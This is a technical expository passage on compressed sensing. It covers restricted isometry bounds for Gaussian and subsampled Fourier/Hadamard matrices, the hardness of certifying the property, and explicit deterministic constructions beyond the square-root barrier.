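Take a collection of supports with k atoms each, any two of which share fewer than k/2 atoms. A standard lemma supplies at least (n/4k)^(k/2) of them. On each support, place the code whose k coefficients all equal 1/√k. Every code has length 1, and any two are more than 1 apart. Their differences are 2k-sparse, so, writing δ for δ_2k, the signals lie in a ball of radius √(1 + δ) and are at least √(1 − δ) apart. By the same comparison of volumes as for the net, m-dimensional space has room for at most (1 + 2√((1 + δ)/(1 − δ)))^m such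 points. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ k log(n/4k) / [2 log(1 + 2√((1 + δ)/(1 − δ)))],

which for δ = 1/√2 is about 0.28 k log(n/4k).

The logarithmic factor comes from requiring stability. Uniqueness in exact arithmetic needs only m = 2k dimensions, which full-spark dictionaries achieve, but with so few dimensions some codes that are far apart produce almost the same signal. The constant 0.28 is far from tight. With 10,000 atoms, the inequality requires at most about 260 dimensions for any k, so it excludes nothing in the running example.

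### What the proof certifies at m = 1,000 and n = 10,000

The net argument is wasteful at this size. Even for a single active atom, the version with 9^k points bounds the probability that the Cai–Zhang condition fails by only 0.34. The singular-value bounds that Candes and Tao use are sharper. For a fixed group of s atoms, and apart from a correction that vanishes for large m, every unit vector x on the group satisfies

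1 − √(s/m) − t ≤ ‖Dx‖ ≤ 1 + √(s/m) + t,

except with probability at most exp(−mt²/2) on each side. A union bound multiplies this probability by the number of groups.

For uniqueness with k = 23, the groups have 46 atoms, and the lower limit must stay above zero. Since √(46/1,000) is 0.214, t can be as large as 0.785, and the failure probability for one group is at most e^(−308.5). There are about e^(290.6) groups, so the probability that any group fails is below 2 × 10⁻⁸. The same calculation gives a bound of 0.03 for k = 24 and a bound above 1, which is uninformative, for k = 25. But the lower limit at k = 23 is close to zero, so this guarantee is of little use against noise. If the error in the code may be at most four times the noise, ‖Dx‖ must stay above 1/2, and the calculation certifies this for up to 4 active atoms.

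For ℓ1 minimization, the Cai–Zhang condition requires ‖Dx‖ to lie between 0.541 and 1.307 for every unit vector x supported on 2k atoms. The upper limit is harder to meet. With k = 1, t can be 0.262, and the probability that any of the fifty million pairs fails the condition is at most about 7 × 10⁻⁸. With k = 2, there are 4 × 10¹⁴ groups of four atoms and the bound exceeds 1, so this argument certifies recovery only for codes with one active atom.

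Multiplying D by a suitable constant improves this a little. The rescaling uses some of the slack in the lower limit to reduce the isometry constant, and it does not change which code ℓ1 minimization selects. The calculation then certifies 3 active atoms, no more than coherence does.

| Guarantee for every code in the Gaussian dictionary | Active atoms |
|---|---|
| Coherence: uniqueness and ℓ1 recovery | 3 |
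| Restricted isometry: ℓ1 recovery | 1, or 3 after rescaling |
| Restricted isometry: uniqueness, error at most four times the noise | 4 |
| Restricted isometry: uniqueness with almost no margin | 23 |
| Full spark: uniqueness in exact arithmetic | 500 |

The advantage of restricted isometry appears only at larger sizes. With a million dimensions and ten million atoms, the same ratio as before, the calculation certifies ℓ1 recovery for about 1,700 active atoms, or 3,300 after rescaling. Coherence certifies about 65 for a Gaussian dictionary of this size, and the Welch bound rules out a coherence certificate above 527 for any dictionary of this size. The thousandfold increase in m raises the restricted isometry guarantee about a thousandfold, but the Welch limit only about thirtyfold.

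The constants are poor at every size. For n = 2m, Candes and Tao's theorem covers codes with up to 0.023 percent of the n coefficients active. Their experiments used n = 512 and n = 1,024, with 100 random codes at each setting, and ℓ1 minimization always succeeded up to about 17 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the theorem covers every code and the experiments sampled random ones.

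Much of the remaining gap comes from the restricted isometry condition itself. Blanchard and colleagues computed bounds on the constants of Gaussian matrices that were at most twice the values they found by searching for bad groups, and *Improved Bounds on Restricted Isometry Constants for Gaussian Matrices* (2010) tightened them further. Blanchard and colleagues still found restricted isometry "dramatically weaker" than an analysis of projected polytopes, which gives the strong threshold for ℓ1 recovery of all codes. But they also note that restricted isometry applies to many kinds of matrices and algorithms and covers noise without extra work.

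### A sharp threshold for fixed k

For Gaussian matrices and a fixed number of active atoms, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme principal minors of Wishart and deformed GOE matrices*, found the exact limit of δ_k. A Wishart matrix is the Gram matrix of Gaussian vectors, and its principal minors, in their usage, are the Gram matrices of smaller groups of those vectors. Let m and n grow so that m/log n approaches a constant β. Then δ_k converges to λ − 1, where λ is the solution above 1 of

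λ − log λ − 1 = 2k/β.

The probability that D stretches some unit vector on a given group of k atoms to squared length λ is about exp(−m(λ − log λ − 1)/2). There are about n^k groups, so the expected number that reach λ passes from large to small exactly at the value in the formula. A union bound shows that nothing more extreme occurs. Dong and colleagues show that groups this extreme do occur by determining the full set of k by k Gram matrices that groups in a large dictionary approach. Their method also covers sub-Gaussian entries, but the limit then depends on the distribution of the entries and usually has no closed formula.

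It follows that a Gaussian matrix satisfies δ_k ≤ δ with probability approaching one if m/log n stays above

2k/(δ − log(1 + δ)),

and with probability approaching zero if it stays below. Applying this to groups of 2k atoms with δ = 1/√2, Dong and colleagues conclude that about 23.2 k log n dimensions suffice for ℓ1 recovery of every k-sparse code. From the bound of Baraniuk and colleagues, Cai and Zhang had obtained 83.7 k log(n/k).

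With 10,000 atoms, the new figure is 214 dimensions per active atom, which suggests that 1,000 dimensions are enough for 4 active atoms. This estimate comes from a limit theorem and is not guaranteed to hold at this size. Because the threshold is sharp, better probability estimates cannot reduce the constant 23.2 for matrices scaled this way. With fewer dimensions, the Cai–Zhang condition fails, although ℓ1 minimization may still succeed.

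### Checking a given matrix

Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (2012) that testing whether a matrix satisfies the inequalities for a given k and δ is NP-hard. An efficient test would also solve the subset sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a given list add up to a target. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (2012) proves that computing δ_k is also NP-hard, and *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the hardness to approximate tests for every δ between 0 and 1.

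These theorems concern worst-case matrices, and a Gaussian matrix might be easier to check. *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2020) studies tests that never accept a matrix that lacks the property and almost always accept a Gaussian one. Checking the inner products of all pairs of atoms is a fast test of this kind, but it works only for k up to about √(m/log n). For k between √m and m/log n, nearly all Gaussian matrices have the property, but the best known algorithm for certifying it takes time of about n raised to the power k²/m, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Ding and colleagues give evidence that no algorithm does substantially better. They prove this lower bound for methods based on low-degree polynomials, but it is a conjecture for all others.

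A Gaussian dictionary does not need to be tested for restricted isometry, because the union bound bounds the probability of failure in advance. A matrix from another source has no such guarantee. If it has a known structure, a proof may still be possible, and *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3 − o(1))* (2026) gives one well beyond the square-root barrier. Without such structure, a search can disprove the property by finding a nearly dependent group of atoms, but failing to find one does little to show that the property holds.

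Ding and colleagues base their argument on matrices built to exploit this weakness. If we choose a sparse vector x at random and remove from each row of a Gaussian matrix its component along x, the new matrix maps x to zero, so its restricted isometry constant at that sparsity is at least 1. Ding and colleagues remove most of this component rather than all of it, and show that in the range above √m no low-degree polynomial in the entries can reliably distinguish the altered matrix from an untouched Gaussian one.

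## Restricted isometry from randomly chosen Fourier and Hadamard rows

A dictionary can satisfy restricted isometry with far less randomness than a Gaussian matrix. One construction starts with an n by n matrix H whose entries all have absolute value 1 and whose columns are orthogonal. It keeps m rows of H, chosen at random, and divides them by √m. The columns of the resulting matrix D are n atoms of unit length in m dimensions. H is often the discrete Fourier matrix, which turns a signal into its frequencies, or a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1.

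Haviv and Regev (2015), in *The Restricted Isometry Property of Subsampled Fourier Matrices*, give practical reasons for this construction. MRI scanners and radio telescopes measure Fourier coefficients, so their users cannot choose Gaussian rows. The fast Fourier transform also multiplies a vector by such a matrix in about n log n steps, while multiplying by a Gaussian matrix takes mn.

### Why a plain union bound loses too much

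Only the choice of rows is random. Choosing a row fixes all n of its entries at once, so the entries within a row are dependent, and the concentration bound for a single vector becomes much weaker.

Fix a k-sparse unit vector x, and let z_i be the squared absolute value of entry i of Hx. The n values z_i average 1, and ‖Dx‖² is the average of the m sampled values. If D had Gaussian entries, ‖Dx‖² would differ from 1 by a given amount with probability about e^(−cm). With sampled rows of H, some z_i can be as large as k, and the standard bound for averages of such values gives only e^(−cm/k). There are about e^(k log(n/k)) supports, so a union bound needs m to be of order k² log(n/k), which is the square-root barrier again.

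The weaker bound is accurate for some codes. The Walsh matrix is a Hadamard matrix of size n = 2^d whose rows and columns are labeled by d-bit strings. An entry is 1 if its row and column labels both have a one in an even number of positions, and −1 otherwise. Let V be a subspace of k labels, meaning a set closed under bitwise addition modulo 2, and let x equal 1/√k on V and zero elsewhere. Then z_i equals k in n/k of the rows and zero in the rest. A random sample misses all n/k of those rows with probability about e^(−m/k), in which case Dx = 0.

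Few codes concentrate their energy in so few rows. To get beyond the square-root barrier, a proof must take advantage of this.

### The sequence of row counts

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, proved that order k (log n)⁶ rows suffice. Their proof uses only the orthogonality of H and the bound on its entries, so it covers both Fourier and Walsh matrices. Rudelson and Vershynin, in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*, reduced the count to k (log k)² log n log(k log n), and Cheraghchi, Guruswami and Velingker reduced it to k (log k)³ log n. Bourgain obtained k log k (log n)², and Haviv and Regev obtained k (log k)² log n.

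These proofs use a union bound over a sequence of increasingly fine nets. Haviv and Regev scale x so that its absolute coefficients add up to 1. Then Hx is, up to signs, a weighted average of the columns of H, and they approximate it by a plain average of a few columns drawn with those weights as probabilities. To capture the entries of Hx whose squares are about 2^(−i), they draw about 2^i log k columns, so there are roughly n^(2^i log k) possible averages. The finer nets are larger, but this is balanced by the fact that they describe smaller entries, for which a random sample of rows is more reliable. In the final number of rows, the factor of log n comes from the choice of columns. One factor of log k comes from requiring the approximation to hold in nearly every row, and the other from dividing the permitted error among about log k scales.

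Burstein, Iosevich and Krause (2026), in *Fourier Ratio and Restricted Isometry via Entropic Descent*, removed one factor of log k and improved log n to log(2en/k). For any fixed distortion ε below 1/4, where ε is the permitted restricted isometry constant, their count is

m ≥ C k log(2en/k) log(2k),

provided that m is at most n/2. Like the one for Gaussian matrices, this guarantee is uniform.

| Result | Sufficient rows, up to a constant | Growth for k = n^θ | Factor multiplying k at n = 10,000, k = 32 |
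|---|---|---|---|
| Candes and Tao | k (log n)⁶ | k (log n)⁶ | 610,000 |
| Rudelson and Vershynin | k log n (log k)² log(k log n) | k (log n)⁴ | 629 |
| Bourgain | k log k (log n)² | k (log n)³ | 294 |
| Haviv and Regev | k (log k)² log n | k (log n)³ | 111 |
| Burstein and colleagues | k log(2en/k) log(2k) | k (log n)² | 31 |

Here θ is any fixed number between 0 and 1. The last column omits the constants, which are large or unspecified. One step of the 2026 proof requires m ≥ 64k/ε², which is more than 1,024 rows even for a single active atom, so the proof gives no guarantee in the running example.

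For large dictionaries with n a fixed multiple of m, the new count allows k of order m/(log m · log log m), an improvement on the m/(log m)³ from Haviv and Regev's count. For Gaussian matrices, k can be proportional to m.

### The 2026 proof

Burstein and colleagues approximate the numbers z_i by comparing the entries of Hx with a series of thresholds. For real H and x, the thresholds are a_j = (1 + η)^j, where η is a small multiple of ε. They run from about η/4 to just above √k, the largest possible entry of Hx. For each row and threshold, the entry lies above a_j, below −a_j or between the two. These comparisons determine every z_i up to a relative error of order η and a negligible additive error.

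A full list of the answers would be far too long for a union bound, so the proof uses a predictor and records only the predictor's mistakes.

The predictor is a probability distribution over the 2n vectors with a single nonzero entry, equal to √k or −√k. Its mean w is an estimate of x, and the entries of Hw give the predictions. The distribution starts uniform, so w = 0 and every prediction is "between". The procedure works through the thresholds from highest to lowest, checking each row in turn. If an entry of Hx lies clearly above a_j but the prediction is "between", the procedure records the row, the threshold and the correct answer. It then raises the probability of vectors that have a positive inner product with that row of H and lowers the probability of the rest. Entries within a factor of 1 ± η of a threshold need no correction, because either answer is accurate enough.

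Relative entropy, used as a potential, bounds the number of corrections. Let Q be a probability distribution with mean x on the same 2n vectors. The relative entropy of Q with respect to the predictor's distribution P is the sum of Q(v) log(Q(v)/P(v)) over the vectors v, and it is never negative. If x has k coefficients equal to 1/√k, then Q assigns probability 1/k to each of k vectors. P starts as the uniform distribution, which assigns each of them 1/(2n), so the relative entropy starts at log(2n/k). For every k-sparse unit vector, some Q gives a starting value of at most log(2en/k).

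Each correction at threshold a_j lowers the relative entropy by at least 3η²a_j²/(32k). If d_j is the number of corrections at that threshold, then

Σ a_j² d_j ≤ (32/(3η²)) k log(2en/k).

Anyone who knows H and the record of corrections can rerun the procedure and reconstruct the approximate z_i without knowing x, so the union bound only has to cover the possible records. A simpler version of the argument, with a record over all n rows, gives a count of k(log n)².

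To improve the bound further, the proof draws a second, independent sample of rows and keeps only the rows in exactly one of the two samples, which number fewer than 2m on average. Given this set, each row is equally likely to have come from either sample, so the difference between the two sums of z_i is a sum with independent random signs. The proof now has to locate the corrections among order m rows instead of n, which replaces one log n with log(2k) when m is near the required number of rows.

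A correction at a high threshold also affects the predictions at all lower ones, so the union bound counts it repeatedly. The weights a_j² on these repeated counts shrink geometrically, so the repetition adds only a constant factor. Keeping one predictor throughout avoids having to count a separate approximation at each scale. For fixed η, the two sums, each close to m, then differ by at most order √(Km) simultaneously for all x, where K = k log(2en/k) log(2k). This difference is a small fraction of m once m is a large multiple of K.

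The last step is to show that the first sample is accurate, not merely similar to the second. If the first sample fails for some x, we can select such an x using that sample alone. The second sample is independent of this selection, so it gives nearly the right energy for this x with probability at least 3/4. Since the two samples almost always agree for every x, the first rarely fails. Burstein and colleagues acknowledge that discussions with ChatGPT contributed mathematical suggestions to the argument based on a common potential.

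The proof uses sparsity only through the inequality ‖x‖₁ ≤ √k‖x‖, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, so it also covers vectors with many small coefficients. For example, the coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on satisfy the inequality with k = 3, even though none of them is zero. When x holds the Fourier coefficients of a signal, ‖x‖₁/‖x‖ is the Fourier ratio, which Aldaleh, Burstein and colleagues study as a measure of complexity in *The Fourier Ratio and Complexity of Signals* (2025). Exact uniqueness does not extend to all vectors that satisfy the inequality, because the difference between two of them may violate it. Burstein and colleagues prove approximate recovery for these vectors instead.

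The improved count applies to finite matrices with entries of equal size. For general systems of bounded orthonormal functions, *Fourier Ratio Bounds and Sensitivity to Sensor Placement* (2026) still relies on a count of order k (log k)² log n.

### A lower bound from the Walsh matrix

Błasiok, Lopatto and colleagues (2019) proved in *An Improved Lower Bound for Sparse Reconstruction from Subsampled Hadamard Matrices* that restricted isometry requires at least order k log k log(n/k) randomly chosen rows of the Walsh matrix. Their proof uses codes supported on subspaces with k elements. There are at least 2^(log₂ k · log₂(n/k)) such subspaces, and a sample of m rows maps any one of these codes to zero with probability about e^(−m/k). The expected number of these codes that D maps to zero therefore stays large until m reaches the order of the bound.

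The expected number could be large only because of a few unusual samples. Błasiok and colleagues rule this out by bounding the variance. For most pairs of subspaces, the two sets of rows that the sample must miss overlap very little, so missing one set is nearly independent of missing the other. If m is below a small constant times k log k log(n/k), then with probability approaching one, D maps some nonzero k-sparse vector to zero.

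Such a vector splits into two codes with k/2 active atoms each that produce the same signal, so uniqueness fails and no recovery method can avoid the problem. A Walsh matrix of size 8,192 is close to the running example. With 1,000 random rows, the expected number of 64-element subspaces whose codes D maps to zero is about 750,000. It is therefore very likely that some pair of codes with only 32 active atoms each shares a signal, whereas a Gaussian dictionary of this size makes every code with up to 500 active atoms unique.

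Such codes are exceptional. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes that on the order of k log n random rows are enough for one code fixed in advance.

The lower bound of Błasiok and colleagues applies when n and k are powers of two and both k and n/k are at least (log₂ n)¹². These conditions can first be met at n = 2¹⁸⁰, so the result describes growth rates rather than practical sizes. Within this range, the number of rows that Burstein and colleagues prove sufficient matches the lower bound up to a constant. For k = n^θ, both numbers grow like k(log n)², while a Gaussian matrix needs only order k log n rows. For k very small or very close to n, there is no matching lower bound.

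The match also means that no proof using only orthogonality and flat entries can improve the order in this range. The Fourier matrix might still need fewer rows. Rudelson and Vershynin give k log n as the conjectured count, and Bandeira, Lewis and Mixon proved that the Fourier matrix needs at least on the order of k log n rows. If n is prime, the group behind the Fourier matrix has only trivial subgroups, so the Walsh argument has no direct counterpart. A theorem of Chebotarëv also implies that, for prime n, any m rows form a full-spark dictionary, so only stability remains in question.

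*Nearly Optimal Bounds on the Fourier Sampling Numbers of Besov Spaces* (Siegel, 2025) gives evidence that Fourier measurements are at some disadvantage to general linear measurements, even with the best choice of frequencies. For one class of smooth functions, the worst-case error from m Fourier coefficients exceeds that from the best m linear measurements by a factor of at least order (log m)^0.15.

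### Dependence on the distortion

The counts above treat the distortion ε as fixed. When ε shrinks, Haviv and Regev's count grows like ε⁻², apart from logarithmic factors, while Bourgain's grows like ε⁻⁶. Burstein and colleagues prove a version of their result with the explicit count

C ε⁻⁵ k log(2en/k) log(2k/ε).

Of the five powers of 1/ε, two come from the bound on the corrections, one from their repeated use at lower thresholds, and two from requiring the two samples to agree within a fraction ε. At ε = 0.1, the factor ε⁻⁵ is 100,000, while the corresponding factor in Haviv and Regev's count is about 530, so their older bound may be better at practical sizes. Burstein and colleagues remark that "with some work" ε⁻² log(2/ε) could replace ε⁻⁵, but they do not give the proof, and the best possible dependence on ε remains open.

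The dependence on ε does not affect the order of growth for exact sparse recovery. Burstein and colleagues derive uniqueness and ℓ1 recovery from restricted isometry for groups of 3k atoms with ε = 1/8, so ε can stay fixed as the dictionary grows. The dependence matters when D must preserve lengths almost exactly, as in Johnson–Lindenstrauss maps.

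## Explicit matrices that beat the square-root barrier

A matrix is explicit if a deterministic algorithm can compute its entries in time polynomial in its size. Random matrices usually satisfy restricted isometry with k nearly proportional to m, but any single draw may fail, and nobody knows an efficient test for this. In 2007 Terence Tao asked for explicit matrices that do as well. All explicit constructions at the time reached only k of order √m. A 2010 construction improved on this by a factor of a tiny power of m, and one from November 2026 reaches almost m^(2/3).

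### Row sums stop at √m

Expanding ‖Dx‖² for a k-sparse vector x gives ‖x‖² plus one term x_i x_j⟨d_i, d_j⟩ for each ordered pair of different atoms. No inner product exceeds the coherence μ in absolute value, so

|‖Dx‖² − ‖x‖²| ≤ μ(‖x‖₁² − ‖x‖²) ≤ (k − 1)μ‖x‖².

The last step uses ‖x‖₁² ≤ k‖x‖² and gives δ_k ≤ (k − 1)μ. This short proof appears in Bourgain, Dilworth and colleagues (2010), *Explicit constructions of RIP matrices and related problems*. Gershgorin's theorem gives the same bound. It shows that every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of k atoms differs from 1 by at most the largest row sum of the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries. Each row has k − 1 such entries, with absolute values at most μ.

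The estimate gives δ_2k < 1, and so uniqueness, when (2k − 1)μ < 1. This is the same as the coherence condition k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, which the Welch bound limits to order √m active atoms, or 17 in the running example. For ℓ1 recovery through the Cai–Zhang condition, the limit is 12.

A construction by Ronald DeVore, described by Gamarnik (2018) in *Explicit construction of RIP matrices is Ramsey-hard*, reaches order √m using polynomials. For a prime q and a degree r, each row corresponds to a pair (x, y) of residues modulo q, so m = q². Each polynomial P of degree at most r gives one atom, with entry 1/√q wherever y = P(x) and zero elsewhere, so the atom is in effect a plot of P. Two different polynomials agree in at most r points, so the inner product of their atoms is at most r/q, or r/√m. There are q^(r+1) atoms.

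With q = 31 and r = 2, this gives 29,791 atoms in 961 dimensions with a coherence of at most 2/31 ≈ 0.065. In a dictionary made of any 10,000 of these atoms, every code with up to 8 active atoms is unique. For a Gaussian dictionary of about this size, the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness for codes with up to 3 active atoms.

Sharper eigenvalue estimates cannot help every matrix with low coherence. Steiner equiangular tight frames have the lowest possible coherence, but their spark is only of order √m. *The Road to Deterministic Matrices* traces this small spark to groups of atoms that all have inner product −μ with one another. The Gram matrix of k such atoms has the eigenvalue 1 − (k − 1)μ, so the row-sum estimate is exact. *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021) also notes that the row-sum analysis is sharp for all Steiner frames. Low coherence therefore does not guarantee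 restricted isometry at sparsity levels beyond √m.

### Flat restricted isometry

To get further, a proof can use the signs of the inner products, or their phases if the entries are complex. Bourgain and colleagues reduced this to a question about plain sums of atoms. A dictionary satisfies flat restricted isometry of order k with constant θ if

|⟨Σ_{i∈I} d_i, Σ_{j∈J} d_j⟩| ≤ θ√(|I||J|)

for all disjoint sets I and J of at most k atoms each. Every coefficient here equals 1, which makes the condition much easier to study with number theory than an eigenvalue.

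Flat restricted isometry implies the ordinary kind with δ_k at most a constant times θ log k. The logarithm comes from splitting coefficients into levels by size. Let x and y be unit vectors with disjoint supports of at most k atoms, and suppose first that their coefficients are nonnegative. Level ν of each vector contains the coefficients between 2^(−ν) and 2^(1−ν). A vector with entries between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of vectors with entries 0 and 1, so after rescaling, the flat bound applies to each pair of levels. Only about ½ log₂ k levels matter, because the coefficients below them contribute almost nothing. Adding up the bounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a factor of order log k.

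The proof splits other coefficients into positive and negative, real and imaginary parts, which weakens the bound by a constant factor. It then goes from pairs of vectors with disjoint supports to a single vector by averaging over all ways of dividing that vector's support into two halves.

The reduction loses little. Bandeira and colleagues applied it to Gaussian matrices and recovered restricted isometry with order k(log k)² log n dimensions, only about a factor of (log k)² more than usual. The difficulty is finding an explicit matrix whose flat sums can be estimated.

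### Cancellation among quadratic phases

Bourgain and colleagues use m = p dimensions for a large prime p. Their atoms u_{a,b} have the entries

p^(−1/2) exp(2πi(ax² + bx)/p), for x = 0, 1, …, p − 1,

where a comes from a set A and b from a set B. The entries are complex, but replacing each one by a suitable 2 by 2 block of real numbers doubles the size of the matrix and leaves the restricted isometry constants unchanged.

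Two atoms with the same a and different b are orthogonal. If a ≠ a′, let c = a − a′ and d = b − b′. Completing the square turns cx² + dx into c(x + d/(2c))² − d²/(4c), with division modulo p. The remaining sum over x is a quadratic Gauss sum, which has absolute value √p, so the inner product has absolute value 1/√p. Apart from a sign and a fixed factor, its phase is exp(−2πi(d²/(4c))/p).

Now let I and J contain √p atoms each. Their p inner products have size at most 1/√p, so even without cancellation their sum is at most √p, which corresponds to θ = 1. Reducing this bound by any fixed power of p is enough to pass √m. If the flat sums at k = √p are at most p^(1/2−ε), flat restricted isometry holds with θ of about p^(−ε/2). One can then divide larger supports into s groups of √p atoms and apply the bound to each pair of groups. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the loss to a factor of s,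 so s can be a small power of p.

The saving depends on the choice of B, the set of numbers whose digits in base 2M are all below M. Adding two of them never produces a carry, so sums in B behave like sums of digit vectors. The proof also uses the additive energy of a set S, which is the number of solutions of s₁ + s₂ = s₃ + s₄ in S and is at most |S|³. The outline in Ford, Kutzarova and Shakan, *Explicit RIP matrices*, reduces the cancellation of phases to the condition that every subset S of B with at least p^0.49 elements has energy smaller than |S|³ by a power of p.

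If some S violated this condition, then by the Balog–Szemerédi–Gowers lemma, a standard tool of additive combinatorics, S would contain two large subsets with few distinct differences between them. This is impossible for vectors of digits, because the number of distinct differences between subsets T₁ and T₂ is at least (|T₁||T₂|)^τ for some τ above 1/2.

The excess of τ over 1/2 is tiny, and several estimates in the proof reduce the gain further. The same five authors improved the gain in a 2011 conference paper. Ford and colleagues kept that construction but used stronger results from additive combinatorics. In one of these results, an estimate of the energy between a set and its multiples, the relevant exponent had risen from 1/10,430 to 1/3.

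| Construction | Exponent of m in k |
|---|---|
| DeVore | 1/2 |
| Bourgain and colleagues, original paper | 1/2 + 5.5 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Bourgain and colleagues, conference paper | 1/2 + 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Ford and colleagues | 1/2 + 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Sources differ on the size of the original gain. The table uses the figure from the latest source, but the value Ford and colleagues report corresponds to about 5 × 10⁻²³. *Explicit Matrices with the Restricted Isometry Property* (Mixon, 2014) explains the ideas behind the construction and optimizes its exponent.

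Even the largest of these gains has no effect at any practical size. The factor m^(8.15 × 10⁻⁸) reaches 2 only when m has about 3.7 million digits. The matrix also has barely more atoms than dimensions, and n reaches 10m only when m has more than three million digits.

Gamarnik gives a reason why explicit matrices with very many atoms are hard to find. Suppose an explicit real matrix with n atoms in m dimensions, where m is of order (log n)², satisfies restricted isometry for k slightly above 2√m, as random matrices do. Color the link between two atoms blue if their inner product is above 1/(2√m), red if it is below −1/(2√m), and white otherwise. Any 2m unit vectors in m dimensions include a pair whose inner product is too large in absolute value for a white link, so fewer than 2m atoms can have only white links among them. If 2√m + 1 atoms had only blue links among them, the matrix would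 at least double the squared length of the vector with equal coefficients on those atoms, which contradicts restricted isometry. Red links lead to a similar contradiction. The matrix would therefore give an explicit three-coloring of the links among n points without large single-colored groups. In 2018, Gamarnik considered such colorings out of reach of known methods.

### The Paley frame

Another candidate is the Paley frame, which is built from the p by p Fourier matrix for a prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The construction keeps the rows whose indices are squares modulo p, rescales them so that the columns are unit vectors, and adds the first coordinate vector as an extra column. The resulting frame has m = (p + 1)/2 dimensions and n = 2m atoms. For p = 5, the six atoms point, after a rotation, along the six lines joining opposite vertices of an icosahedron.

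Apart from the added atom, the inner product of atoms i and j is χ(i − j)/√p, where χ equals 1 for nonzero squares modulo p and −1 for non-squares. The frame is equiangular, like the Steiner frames, but it is also full spark, so any m of its atoms are linearly independent. Bandeira and colleagues conjectured in *The Road to Deterministic Matrices* that it satisfies the restricted isometry property for k up to Cp/(log p)^α, for some constants C and α. If they are right, this frame allows much larger k than the Steiner frames do, even though both have the lowest possible coherence for their size.

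A conjecture in number theory would take the Paley frame at least past √m. It states that for every α > 0 there is a β > 0 such that, for large p,

|Σ_{a,b∈S} χ(a − b)| < |S|^(2−β)

for every set S of more than p^α residues. In a large set of residues, squares and non-squares would then be almost equally common among the differences. Fan Chung proved this for α above 1/2. Bandeira, Mixon and Moreira (2014), in *A conditional construction of restricted isometries*, showed that if it holds for some α below 1/2, flat restricted isometry follows, and the Paley frame satisfies restricted isometry for k = m^γ with any γ below both 1/(2 − β) and 1/(4α). The smaller of those two limits exceeds 1/2. Satake (2020), in *On the restricted isometry property of the Paley matrix*, extended the conclusion to all large primes. For primes that leave remainder 3, the sum above is always zero and carries no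 information, so Satake assumes a version with differences between two sets.

An unconditional proof would have consequences for number theory. Let ω be the size of the largest set of residues whose differences are all squares. Multiplying such a set by a non-square makes all the differences non-squares, so the corresponding atoms have inner products −1/√p, and their Gram matrix has the eigenvalue 1 − (ω − 1)/√p. Restricted isometry with constant δ then implies ω ≤ 1 + δ√p. In these results δ shrinks like a negative power of p, so the proof would show that ω is smaller than √p by a factor that grows like a power of p. The best upper bound Satake cites is √(p/2) + 1.

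### Large and small inner products

Kümmerle and Mixon (2026) avoid cancellation altogether in *Explicit restricted isometries with k = m^(2/3 − o(1))*, where o(1) tends to zero as m grows. Their proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture. The current version of the textbook by Bandeira and colleagues, from July 2026, predates this result and still describes the construction of Bourgain and colleagues as the only unconditional one beyond √m.

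The method separates large and small inner products at a cutoff ν below the coherence μ. For any k atoms, the Gram matrix minus the identity is X + Y, where X contains the entries above ν in absolute value and Y contains the rest. The spectral norm of this symmetric matrix, which is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is at most the sum of the norms of X and Y. The norm of Y is at most kν because no row of Y has absolute values summing to more than kν.

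Bounding the norm of X by its row sums would give kμ, which is too large. But row sums can greatly overestimate a norm when the large entries are scattered. Suppose one atom has inner product μ with k − 1 others, which are orthogonal to one another. In the Gram matrix with its diagonal set to zero, that atom's row sum is (k − 1)μ, but the spectral norm is only μ√(k − 1).

Kümmerle and Mixon turn this into a general bound by drawing a graph with an edge between any two atoms whose inner product exceeds ν in absolute value. Suppose every set U of at most k atoms contains at most c|U|^(3/2) edges. Take sets I and J of atoms, with I no larger than J, and choose a random subset J′ of J that has the same size as I. On average, J′ retains a fraction |I|/|J| of the edges between I and J. The edges between I and J′ number at most 2c(2|I|)^(3/2), because I and J′ together have at most 2|I| atoms and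 the count includes each edge at most twice. So I and J have at most

2^(5/2) c |J| √|I|

edges between them. Dividing by √(|I||J|) leaves at most 2^(5/2) c√k. This is a flat bound on the graph, and passing from flat sums to eigenvalues adds the usual logarithm. For a fixed c, the two parts together give

δ_k ≤ C(μ√k log(2k) + νk)

for some constant C.

When k is close to m^(2/3), both terms are small if μ is about m^(−1/3) and ν is about m^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The Welch bound, roughly m^(−1/2), lies between these two values. The method therefore needs a dictionary in which a few pairs of atoms overlap much more than in an equiangular frame and all other pairs overlap much less.

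### A frame with two inner products

Kümmerle and Mixon take such a dictionary from a strongly regular graph, in which every vertex has the same number of neighbors and the number of common neighbors of two vertices depends only on whether they are adjacent. Let A be the adjacency matrix. Counting two-step walks shows that A² is a combination of A, the identity and the all-ones matrix. So A has only two eigenvalues on the vectors orthogonal to the all-ones vector, and the projection onto either eigenspace is a combination of the same three matrices.

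Each entry of this projection therefore depends only on whether its two vertices are equal, adjacent or neither. Scaling the projection to have ones on the diagonal gives the Gram matrix of a two-distance tight frame, which is a tight frame of unit vectors whose distinct atoms have only two possible inner products. These vectors lie in a space of the same dimension as the eigenspace.

The graph has p⁴ vertices (x, y, z, r), with coordinates modulo a prime p that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. Two vertices are adjacent if

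(x − x′)² + (y − y′)² + (z − z′)² = (r − r′)².

The smaller eigenspace has dimension m = (p − 1)(p² + 1), or about p³. Adjacent vertices give atoms with inner product −μ, where μ is about 1/p, and nonadjacent vertices give atoms with inner product 1/(p² + 1). The magnitudes are therefore about m^(−1/3) and m^(−2/3), as the method requires.

The case p = 11 is close in size to the running example, with 14,641 atoms in 1,220 dimensions. Each atom has an inner product of −0.091 with 1,220 others and of 0.0082 with the remaining 13,420. The coherence, 0.091, is more than three times the Welch floor for this size.

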